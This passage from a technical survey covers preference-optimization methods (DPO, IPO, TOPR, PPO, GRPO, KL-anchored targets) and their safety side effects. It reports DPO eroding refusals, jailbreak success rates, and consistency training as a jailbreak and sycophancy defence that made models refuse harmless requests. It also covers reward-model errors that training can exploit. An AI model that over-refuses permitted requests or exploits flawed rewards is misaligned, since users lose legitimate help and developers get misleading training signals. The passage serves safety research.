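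Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They suggest that the older two-stage method suffers less from it because a regularized reward model never fits the infinite reward differences that such data imply. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

### A finite gap

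Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the loss

(h − 1/(2β))².

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) trains the model to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers by 1/(2β) relative to the reference model, and the loss increases if training goes past that target. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, which makes the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's about 150 times what it was in the reference model.

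Suppose there are only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and everyone prefers the first. DPO drives the first answer toward probability 1 whatever the value of β. IPO gives it a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.51 for β = 10, 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.993 for β = 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained small three-answer models for 18,000 steps. DPO put nearly all the probability on the winning answer at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when β was large. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) builds a version of its safety training on IPO because DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and so can outweigh the KL term.

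*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO sets a target for the gap but not for the two answers' probabilities. In the example where both answers became less probable, the gap of 4.6 is close to IPO's target of 5 for β = 0.1, so that outcome would be nearly ideal under IPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the optimum is a unique distribution if the comparisons cover every answer the reference model can give. They also show that if there are three answers and only two are compared, infinitely many distributions minimize the loss. No preference dataset covers every possible reply to a prompt, so for a language model IPO specifies an endpoint for the gap but does not determine the rest of the distribution.

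### When both answers are refusals

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and asked where that probability goes. They started with the simplest case they could, training on one prompt with one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs.

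| Model | Preferred and rejected tokens | Preferred token's probability | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | none listed |

In the last row, the probability moved to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. In the other rows, part of it moved to tokens that changed the answer.

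The explanation lies in how the last layer computes logits. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the model's hidden vector for the prompt. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Any token whose own vector points in that direction gains. As an invented example, let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" be (3, −1) and "Yes" be (−2, 1), where the first number measures how negative the word is. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 2). A step in that direction changes the logit of "Never" by −5, of "No" by 0 and of "Yes" by +4. The two negative words share most of their negativity, so the subtraction removes it and leaves a direction that favors "Yes". (The step also changes the token vectors themselves, which this example ignores.)

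For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). To compute it, they sum the hidden vectors of each answer, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 preference pairs, with scores that differed between groups. On the UltraFeedback dataset, preferred answers always lost more probability in the groups with higher CHES scores, and they gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of characters that differed between the two answers did not predict the losses.

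This matters for safety training because a model that already refuses most harmful requests will often produce two refusals. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench and sampled two answers to each from the model they were about to train. They marked refusals as preferred and used a reward model to choose when both answers were of the same type. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, but it lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts. Some of the probability lost by the preferred refusals went to answers that complied.

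Training only on pairs of compliant answers lowered refusals about as much, so pairs of refusals weren't the sole cause. This fits the theory, since the two compliant answers in a pair are also similar to each other.

The most effective remedy was to discard most of the data. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 percent also worked, but above that the drop returned. Adding ordinary training on the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. The added term sets a target for the preferred answer's own probability, which the gap between the two answers does not. Preferred answers also lost probability when IPO replaced DPO, in both the one-token tests and the CHES comparison. IPO's finite target for the gap limits how far apart the two answers move, but displacement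 can begin with the first step.

Later work treats the problem as open. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) says that DPO tends to take both answers' probabilities to zero, and looks for replacements for the KL divergence that would prevent this. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue. Its method uses pairs that are too similar to judge small trial changes to the weights, rather than training on those pairs directly. A good change must make the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, two requirements that DPO merges into a single gap.

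### Fresh samples and stored samples

REINFORCE, the basic method of reinforcement learning, moves each generated answer's log-probability up or down in proportion to its score. When the score is negative, this is gradient ascent on the answer's NLL, the same kind of update that ruined models in unlearning. Yet developers have trained with negative scores for years without models constantly collapsing, because the model has to generate an answer before training can penalize it.

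In the one-token example, suppose the unwanted token scores −1 and any other token scores 0. Each time the unwanted token appears in a sample, z falls by 1 − p. If each sample is drawn from the current model, the token appears with probability p, so z falls by p(1 − p) on average. If the samples come from a stored set that the original model generated at p = 0.5, the token makes up half of them throughout training, so z falls by 0.5(1 − p) on average.

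| Samples | Average change in z per step | z after 10 steps | z after 100 steps | z after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | −p(1 − p) | −1.9 | −4.5 | −6.9 |
| Stored | −0.5(1 − p) | −3.9 | −48.8 | −498.8 |

With fresh samples, the penalty behaves almost exactly like unlikelihood. With stored samples, it is gradient ascent at half strength. (The same fading also leaves rare failures in place. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 samples, training on fresh samples will seldom see it.)

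Stored samples are common because generating text takes a lot of compute. Most systems generate a large batch and take several training steps on it, and some run generation and training on separate machines, so the answers always come from a slightly older version of the model. Engineers call training *on-policy* if the current model produced the samples and *off-policy* if another model or an earlier version did.

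### Tapering the penalty

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, write out what REINFORCE maximizes on stored samples. Let μ(y) be the probability that the old model gave to answer y, and π(y) the probability that the current model gives to it. With scores of +1 and −1, the objective is

Σ over good answers of μ(y) log π(y) − Σ over bad answers of μ(y) log π(y).

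The first sum is ordinary training on the good answers, and it is largest when the model produces them in the same proportions as before. The second sum is gradient ascent on the bad answers, so it has no upper limit.

Their fix, TOPR, leaves the gradient for good answers unchanged and multiplies the gradient for each bad answer by π(y)/μ(y), capped at 1. If a bad answer has become a hundred times less probable, its gradient is multiplied by 0.01. In the one-token example, this changes the average step on stored samples from 0.5(1 − p) to p(1 − p), the same as for fresh samples. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the tapered objective has an upper limit. They also prove that if the multiplier can't fall to zero, for example because it has a minimum of 0.01, the objective has no upper limit whenever there are negative scores.

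The resulting objective has something close to an endpoint. If at least one stored answer to a prompt is good, and the model could set its probabilities for that prompt freely, the optimum gives the bad answers zero probability and divides all of it among the good ones in their old proportions. Training on the good answers alone has the same optimum. If all the stored answers are bad, the objective doesn't determine where their probability should go.

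The experiments used Llama 3 8B and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with 16 stored answers per problem and no KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs had no readable final answer. DPO performed well but finished clearly below TOPR. Training on correct answers alone was stable but substantially less accurate than TOPR. These last two objectives share an optimum on prompts with a correct answer, so that optimum cannot explain the benefit of the bad answers. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the benefit to a drop in the number of problems that the model rarely or never solved.

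The other common way to soften the penalty is to subtract a baseline from every score. A baseline of −0.5 turns scores of +1 and −1 into +1.5 and −0.5. With fresh samples, a baseline doesn't change the average update, but with stored samples it changes the objective. Le Roux and colleagues show that a negative baseline then amounts to a KL penalty toward the old model, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a similar shift is equivalent to assuming a pessimistic reward model. But to make plain REINFORCE safe in general, the baseline has to be as low as the lowest score, here −1. The bad answers then get a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also finds that plain REINFORCE on another model's samples can settle on an inferior policy unless something bounds the updates.

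### What PPO's clip limits

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) bounds updates in a different way. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it for simulated robots and video games, and it later became a standard method for language models. For each token, let r be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the batch. The advantage A measures how much better the outcome was than expected. PPO maximizes

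min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where the clip function replaces any r outside the range with the nearest end of it. The usual ε is 0.2. For a bad token with A = −1, there are three cases.

| Ratio r | Value of the objective | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | −0.8, constant | no push |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | −r | push down |
| Above 1.2 | −r | push down, harder as r rises |

The clip removes the downward push on a penalized token only when the token has become at least 20 percent less probable since the batch was generated. If the token has become much more probable, the penalty stays active however high the probability ratio r goes. For good tokens, the upward push stops when r is above 1.2 and stays active when r is below 0.8.

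The objective is flat below 0.8, so this term does not raise the token's probability again, as with H2DF's lower hinge. Updates for other tokens can lower it further through the shared weights.

The 0.8 threshold is relative to the answer's probability at the start of each batch, so the clip limits how much the probability falls within a batch but not how far it falls over many batches. After each batch, PPO replaces the old model with the current one, and r returns to 1. A bad answer that starts at probability 0.5 can fall to 0.4 in the first batch, 0.32 in the second, about 0.05 after ten and 0.000007 after fifty, as long as it keeps appearing in the samples. The fall eventually slows because each batch uses fresh samples, which often don't include an answer once it becomes rare. At a probability of 1 percent, the bad answer has about an even chance of not appearing in a batch with 64 new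 answers to the prompt.

The clip is still useful. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, Schulman and colleagues' PPO averaged 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without any clip or penalty. On a large stored dataset, though, there is no next batch to reset the ratio. In Le Roux and colleagues' GSM8K runs, most of the data soon fell outside the clip range, and PPO stopped improving.

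### Over-suppressed tokens and collapse

Much recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clip but calculates the advantage with less computation. The model generates several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a below-average answer gets the same negative advantage, even if most of the answer was fine.

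*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that when training penalizes bad answers, the probability of correct answers can stay flat or fall, as in DPO. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, traced training collapse in models that learn to use a search engine to the same effect. In the run they describe in detail, the probability of correct answers declined slowly between steps 60 and 120 while the reward was still rising. After about step 120 it dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed the 60 steps of warning.

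By step 140, about 60 percent of the wrong answers began with a search that returned the same documents as a correct answer's search, and GRPO was penalizing that search along with the rest of the answer. Deng and colleagues add a penalty when an action's overall probability falls, and apply it only to the tokens responsible for the drop. This stopped the collapse and raised average scores over GRPO's by 45 percent on a 3-billion-parameter model and 37 percent on a 7-billion-parameter one.

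In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how much good and bad tokens contribute to the loss when the samples are old. Bad tokens dominated, partly because models write longer answers to questions they can't solve. Lowering the bottom of the clip range, which lets training push improbable bad tokens down further, worsened performance and made the model's outputs less varied. Raising the top of the range, which lets training push improbable good tokens up further, helped. BAPO therefore raises both ends of the range at each step until good tokens supply a chosen share of the loss. Training was steadier than with GRPO at every sample age they tested. The chosen share balances the two kinds of update, but it isn't a target for the model's behavior.

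The most direct evidence comes from *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026), which took 1,024 training steps on each batch instead of the usual 4 or so. With the standard clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, training was stable but stalled at a lower accuracy, because the clip discarded more and more tokens. With a range of 0 to 5, accuracy rose quickly and then collapsed. Before the collapse, the average ratio r on tokens with negative advantage dropped sharply, while in stable runs it stayed close to 1.

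They then tested which tokens caused the collapse. In each bad answer, they marked every token with a ratio that had fallen below a threshold such as 0.0001. Removing the marked tokens from training didn't prevent collapse, but removing the later tokens in the same answers did.

The reason is that GRPO weights each token by its own ratio. Suppose the fifth token of an answer has a ratio of 0.0001 and the sixth has a ratio of 0.9. The penalty on the fifth token has almost vanished, as a fading penalty should. The penalty on the sixth still has a weight of 0.9, although the current model would almost never write the five tokens before it. A penalty that fades on every suppressed token can therefore still do harm through the tokens that follow. TOPR avoids this by using the ratio of the whole answer, which here would be tiny.

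Tian and colleagues' method, Mu-GRPO, keeps the wide clip range and drops a bad answer entirely once any of its tokens falls below the threshold. The table shows average percent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, 4 steps per batch | GRPO, 1,024 steps | Mu-GRPO, 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
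| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 |

Mu-GRPO matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models and took about two-thirds as long. The comparison uses each run's best checkpoint, so it provides little evidence about stability at the end of training.

Strong penalties don't always cause collapse. *EAPO* (2026) varied the weights on good and bad answers between 0.05 and 5 in open-ended question answering. A larger weight on bad answers was better at preventing collapse, and a weight of 5 gave the highest reward, though reward fluctuated a lot late in training. A larger weight on good answers brought the model closer to collapse and shortened its answers. Collapse here meant mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing the same few outputs, whereas Tian and colleagues' models lost their ability to solve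 problems.

Xi and colleagues' analysis helps reconcile the results. Penalizing a probable token spreads its probability over alternatives, which keeps outputs varied, but penalizing an already improbable token concentrates the distribution further. A heavy penalty can therefore be useful early in training and harmful later, which is an argument for gradually reducing it. All of these experiments trained models to answer questions or solve problems, and none measured refusals, so the right penalty strength for safety training remains uncertain.

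Fresh sampling doesn't prevent side effects either. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with on-policy reinforcement learning. The chance of solving a test problem in one attempt rose steadily, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell below the original model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. Learning to solve some problems had made correct answers to others less probable, and neither PPO's clip nor a KL penalty prevented it. On-policy training can't easily repair this, because a correct answer that the model no longer samples earns no reward. Nguyen and colleagues got better coverage by training only on problems where correct answers were improbable, with a KL term that penalizes losing answers the original model could give.

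## Which distribution does a KL-anchored objective aim at?

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning limits drift from the reference model and gives the objective a single best distribution over answers. The formula for that distribution takes a few lines to derive.

### Deriving the target

For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to answer y, π(y) the probability that the new model gives to it, and r(y) its reward. Training maximizes

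Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The first sum is the expected reward and the second is KL(new‖reference).

1. Taking out a factor of −β gives −β Σ π(y) [log π(y) − log π₀(y) − r(y)/β].
2. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the bracket is the logarithm of π(y) divided by π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).
3. The products π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum Z gives a proper distribution, π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z.
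4. In terms of π*, the objective is β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Training can't change Z, which depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β. The remaining KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*, the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β). Maximizing reward minus the penalty therefore moves π toward π*.

Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three answers with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the first two probabilities by e², about 7.4, and leaves the third unchanged. After rescaling, the three probabilities are about 0.60, 0.36 and 0.03. The two rewarded answers keep their 5 to 3 ratio.

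*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces this objective to control theory work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used it to train GPT-2 on human comparisons and stated the optimum without deriving it. The proof above comes from *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022). The proof also shows that when a network can't represent π* exactly, the best attainable model is the one with the smallest KL(model‖π*).

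A developer can write down the formula for π* before training but can't compute its probabilities, because Z is a sum over every possible text. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best attainable reward by drawing many samples from the reference model and reweighting them. After training on 2 million continuations, their models still scored well below that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate works only when π* is close to the reference model, because otherwise the texts that π* favors almost never appear in the samples.

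### Without the penalty

When β is 0, the objective is the expected reward alone. If a single answer has the highest reward, the optimum is to give that answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. If several answers tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal, and so is always giving the same one. A pass-or-fail reward nearly always produces such a tie, so the objective has infinitely many optima and does not specify a single distribution.

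Ziegler and colleagues trained a model, without the KL penalty, to continue stories in a positive tone, as judged by a classifier of product reviews. Two of its continuations of the same passage both began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

The target can also move during training. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty, each step aims, to a first approximation, at the current model's passing answers in their current proportions. An ideal step would keep those proportions, but a real step uses a limited number of samples, so the proportions shift by chance and the next step aims at the shifted ones. Huang and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, this noise lowers the model's entropy on average even when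 the average update is zero. A fixed reference model at least gives every step the same target.

### A reversed reward

The formula for π* also holds when the reward is bad. Ziegler and colleagues discovered this by accident when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. They write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model was "still regularizing towards natural language". Their account is brief, but reversing both terms once would reward drift from the reference model, so the bug presumably reversed the combined score and then reversed the penalty again. The target was then the reference model reweighted by exp(−r/β), which favors the answers that people like least.

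The model was trained to continue stories in a positive tone, and the instructions told human raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the story's opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the run had finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

Fluency is therefore poor evidence that training is going well. The run without a penalty had the correct sign but produced obvious nonsense. The run with the reversed sign produced readable text, so a developer who monitored only fluency or distance from the reference model could have missed the problem.

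### From β to a failure rate

A pass-or-fail safety check makes the target much easier to interpret. Let the reward be 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails. If the reference model passes with probability a and the optimum with probability c, Dymetman's formulas are

c = a·e^(1/β) / (a·e^(1/β) + 1 − a),

1/β = log(c/(1 − c)) − log(a/(1 − a)),

KL cost = c·log(c/a) + (1 − c)·log((1 − c)/(1 − a)).

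In the first formula, the penalty weight multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β). The second gives the β needed for a chosen pass rate. The third gives KL(new‖reference) at the optimum, in nats (natural-log units). As the pass rate approaches 1, this divergence approaches −log a.

Suppose the reference model fails 20 percent of the time and the goal is 1 percent. The odds of passing must rise from 4 to 99, so 1/β is log 99 − log 4 = 3.21 and β is 0.31. The resulting KL divergence from the reference model is 0.18 nats, compared with 0.22 if failures were eliminated entirely. If the reference model instead fails half the time, the same β leaves a failure rate of 3.9 percent. The table extends the comparison.

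| Reference failure rate | β needed for 1% failures | KL cost at 1% (nats) | Highest possible cost (nats) | Failure rate at β = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2.22 | 2.30 | 27% |

A value of β therefore doesn't specify an endpoint on its own. The endpoint also depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling the reward for passing has the same effect as halving β. Dymetman recommends stating a target failure rate instead, which has the same meaning for every model. A developer can estimate a by running the check on a batch of the reference model's answers, then calculate β.

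This works for a single prompt, but using an average over prompts can give a misleading β. Suppose a model fails 95 percent of the time on the fifth of prompts that contain jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's refusals) and 1.25 percent of the time on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 20 percent, so the table gives a β of 0.31 for a target of 1 percent. Because the formula applies to each prompt separately, the optimum still fails on 43 percent of the jailbreaks and 8.7 percent of all prompts, far above the target. A developer who wants a failure rate to hold under attack has to set β from the prompts where the model fails most often.

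The formulas also describe the optimum, which a particular run may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. In some experiments they set a target KL value and let the program adjust β, raising it by up to 2 percent per update when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. The targets were 10 nats when training for positive tone and 6 nats for vivid description. A target gives the run a measurable stopping point for how far the model moves, but it doesn't measure whether the model's answers are acceptable.

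### The filtered model

As β shrinks toward 0, the optimum for a pass-or-fail reward approaches the *filtered model*, the reference model conditioned on passing. The filtered model gives failing answers zero probability and divides the reference model's probability for each passing answer by a, so the probabilities of the passing answers stay in the same ratio. In the three-answer example, the two passing answers get probabilities 0.625 and 0.375.

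The filtered model is the closest to the reference model of all distributions that never fail. For any distribution Q that never fails, KL(Q‖reference) equals KL(Q‖filtered) − log a. The −log a term is the same for every Q, and KL(Q‖filtered) is zero only when Q is the filtered model.

A developer can sample from the filtered model without training by generating answers and discarding those that fail the check. With a failure rate of 20 percent, this takes an average of 1.25 attempts per accepted answer. Training is worthwhile when the check is slow, when most answers fail, or when users will run the model without the check.

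For any β above 0, the optimum is a mixture of passing and failing answers, and the failing ones also keep their relative proportions from the reference model. A pass-or-fail reward therefore reduces how often the model fails without making its failures milder. If one failure in a thousand was catastrophic in the reference model, one in a thousand of the remaining failures is too.

The filtered model is the ideal, but whether a model can be trained directly toward it depends on the order of the KL divergence. A KL-anchored objective uses *reverse KL*, KL(model‖target), which averages log(model/target) over the model's own answers. The filtered model gives a failing answer zero probability, while any softmax model gives it positive probability, so this ratio is infinite. The loss is therefore infinite whether the model fails half the time or once in a billion answers, and training has no gradient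 to follow.

*Forward KL* is KL(target‖model), which averages over the target's answers, all of which pass. In the 20 percent example, it is −log 0.8 = 0.22 nats at the start of training and −log 0.99 = 0.01 nats at the anchored optimum with 1 percent failures. The developer can easily minimize it by sampling from the reference model, keeping the answers that pass, and training on them in the ordinary way.

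Forward KL can work poorly when the network can't represent the filtered model. Dymetman built a small example with sequences of three symbols, in which a sequence passed if its first and last symbols matched. The trained model chose each symbol based only on the one before it, so it couldn't use the first symbol to choose the last. The reference model passed 35 percent of the time, and the best possible fit under forward KL passed only 39 percent. With a small β, the model trained on the anchored objective almost always passed, but only because it generated nearly the same sequence every time, an extreme case of mode collapse. For safety training, a 39 percent pass rate would be useless, however well the model preserved the variety of passing answers. Large networks can represent far more than this one, but we can't assume that they can represent a given filter exactly.

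### Fitting a stated distribution

Writing the objective as a distance to a target distribution separates two decisions that an objective built from a reward and a penalty combines. Korbak, Perez and Buckley describe these decisions as choosing the distribution that represents the desired behavior and finding a way to approximate it. Either can fail without the other. The reversed reward defined a bad target that training approximated well, while Dymetman's model had a good target that it couldn't represent.

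They also argue that distribution matching, rather than reward maximization, explains why KL-anchored training works. Maximizing reward without a KL term degrades a model's text, while some methods that minimize a KL divergence without maximizing reward perform about as well as KL-anchored training. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, concludes that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a special case of distribution matching, and that distribution matching allows more kinds of target.

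| Method | Target | Order of KL |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | the stored answers | forward |
| Distributional policy gradients | any distribution the developer can score | forward |
| Reward with a KL penalty | the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β) | reverse |
| On-policy distillation | a teacher model's answers | reverse |

Distributional policy gradients train on the model's own samples, as reinforcement learning does, but weight them differently. Suppose the target distribution is proportional to a score P(y), and let Z be the sum of the scores over all answers. In the version Korbak and colleagues recommend, the weight on a sampled answer is P(y)/π(y) − Z. To aim at the filtered model, the developer sets P(y) to π₀(y) for passing answers and to 0 for failing ones, which makes Z equal to the reference pass rate.

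With a pass rate of 0.8, passing answers start with a weight of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and failing answers with −0.8. As a passing answer gains probability, its weight falls, reaching zero when π(y) equals π₀(y)/0.8, its probability under the filtered model. If π(y) rises further, the weight turns negative and training pushes π(y) back down. Failing answers keep their weight of −0.8 but are sampled less often as their probability falls. Subtracting Z as a baseline reduces noise in the updates. In experiments by Korbak and colleagues, it made training more stable with small batches and brought models closer to their targets.

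This approach can also specify properties of a whole collection of texts, such as that half of them mention women. A reward that scores each text separately can't express that goal, because a proportion can only be measured across the collection.

### Distilling a prompt

Scoring every possible answer is hard when the goal is a general behavior such as mentioning risks. A developer can instead write a prompt that produces the behavior and use the prompted model as the target. The student starts as a copy of the same model but doesn't see that prompt. After successful training, it answers as if the prompt were there.

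Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) tried this with safety warnings in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. Their benchmark has 104 facts from health and safety authorities, with 5,616 training prompts and 5,681 test prompts from different subject areas. In one example, a user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The teacher's prompt contains the fact that children under two shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes and an instruction to help and include the warning. The student sees only the user's question.

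At each step, the student generates an answer and the teacher assigns a probability to each token. The training signal on a token is the logarithm of the student's probability minus the logarithm of the teacher's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the difference is 6.4 and training sharply lowers the token's probability. The difference is zero when the two probabilities match, and training raises the token's probability when the student's is below the teacher's. Reverse KL stays finite because the teacher's softmax gives every token a nonzero probability.

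The alternative is to collect the teacher's answers once and train the student to imitate them. On subjects that neither method had trained on, the on-policy method gave more reliable warnings than imitation for two of three models and matched it for the third. Two of the three models also handled harmless questions at least as well as before, but Llama-3.1-8B's score on those questions fell from 0.89 to 0.81 because it refused too often. Another trained model learned the warning but did not fully match the target. It began its answer to the tomato question by declining to give a recipe, although the teacher had been prompted not to refuse to engage.

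### Matching the answer to a clean prompt

Consistency training gives the extra text to the student instead of the teacher. For example, a model may refuse a direct request for a phishing script but comply when the user says it is for a film scene. The training target for the film version is the model's own answer to the direct request. No one has to write a refusal, and the target stays up to date when the developer changes the model's general behavior.

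Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested the simplest version on Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They sampled each model's answers to clean prompts and trained it for one pass to give the same answers to the altered prompts. The training cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini on the ClearHarm benchmark from 67.8 to 2.9 percent, but it also made the model substantially more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. The loss specified a target response for jailbreaks but not for those requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of such requests would solve the problem, but they didn't test this.

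They also ran DPO on the same material, using the answer to the clean prompt as the preferred response and the answer to the jailbreak as the rejected one. DPO often reduced jailbreaks at least as much as imitation did, but it reduced helpfulness more. This is one of the more direct comparisons between a stated target and an open-ended loss, because both methods used the same desired answers. The result favors the stated target only if helpfulness matters as much as stopping the last few jailbreaks.

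A developer can also match internal activations. The altered and clean prompts end in the same text, and Irpan and colleagues trained the model's activations on that text in the altered prompt toward those in the clean one. Averaged over two sets of jailbreaks, attacks on Gemini succeeded 38.1 percent of the time after this training, compared with 5.7 percent after imitation, but the model answered 88.3 percent of harmless requests rather than 75.5 percent. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the idea to other internal targets, including attention weights, and to attacks that write the start of the model's reply.

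Another weakness of imitating stored answers is that, with one answer per prompt, the optimum gives that exact answer a probability of 1, whereas the model itself would have varied its wording. Han and colleagues avoid this by using their on-policy method for consistency training too. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's mistaken view, the models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4 percent of the time before training, 11.2 percent after imitation and 8.1 percent after the on-policy method.

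Both methods cut the success rate of fixed jailbreaks from 32–38 percent to at most 4 percent. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. On held-out requests, the attacker succeeded about 97 percent of the time against undefended models and about 1 percent or less after on-policy training. It is unclear how much better this is than imitation, because the abstract gives imitation an average defense rate of 87 percent, while the detailed results imply about 95 percent.

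The side effects differed more. After jailbreak training by imitation, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10 percent on all three tests of general ability, while the on-policy version kept much of its ability. Both methods used the same teacher, so the teacher's behavior can't explain the difference. Huang and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on noise in the updates. When the student already matches the teacher, the on-policy update is zero for every sample, whereas imitation still makes random updates that cancel only on average. When the two are far apart, on-policy updates can be noisier. A student that complies with a jailbreak starts far from a teacher that refuses, so this theory doesn't clearly predict which method should do better at the start.

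All these methods depend on the model already behaving well under some prompt. If a model complied with a direct request, consistency training would teach it to comply with the jailbroken version too. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only the examples in which the model refused the direct request and answered the jailbreak, which left 830 to 1,330 per model.

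## When does the KL anchor fail?

The KL penalty can give reinforcement learning a finite optimum, which is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β). But this optimum may not exist if the reward contains extreme errors. Even if it exists, it may concentrate on a few answers, or the network may be unable to represent it. The reference model may also be a poor substitute for the people it learned to imitate.

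### Extreme errors in the reward

A reward model only approximates what its designers want. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write its score, the proxy reward U, as V + X, where V is the answer's true utility and X is the error. They show that the result of training depends on how quickly errors on the reference model's answers become rarer as they get larger.

An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. Financial returns are a well-known example, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

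Suppose the reference model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. A new model usually behaves like the reference model, but with probability 10/t it gives an answer whose error exceeds t. These errors average 1.5t, so they raise the average error by about 15 regardless of t.

| Threshold t | Reference model exceeds it | New model exceeds it | KL(new‖reference), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
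| 100 | once in 10^6 answers | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | once in 10^9 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | once in 10^12 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
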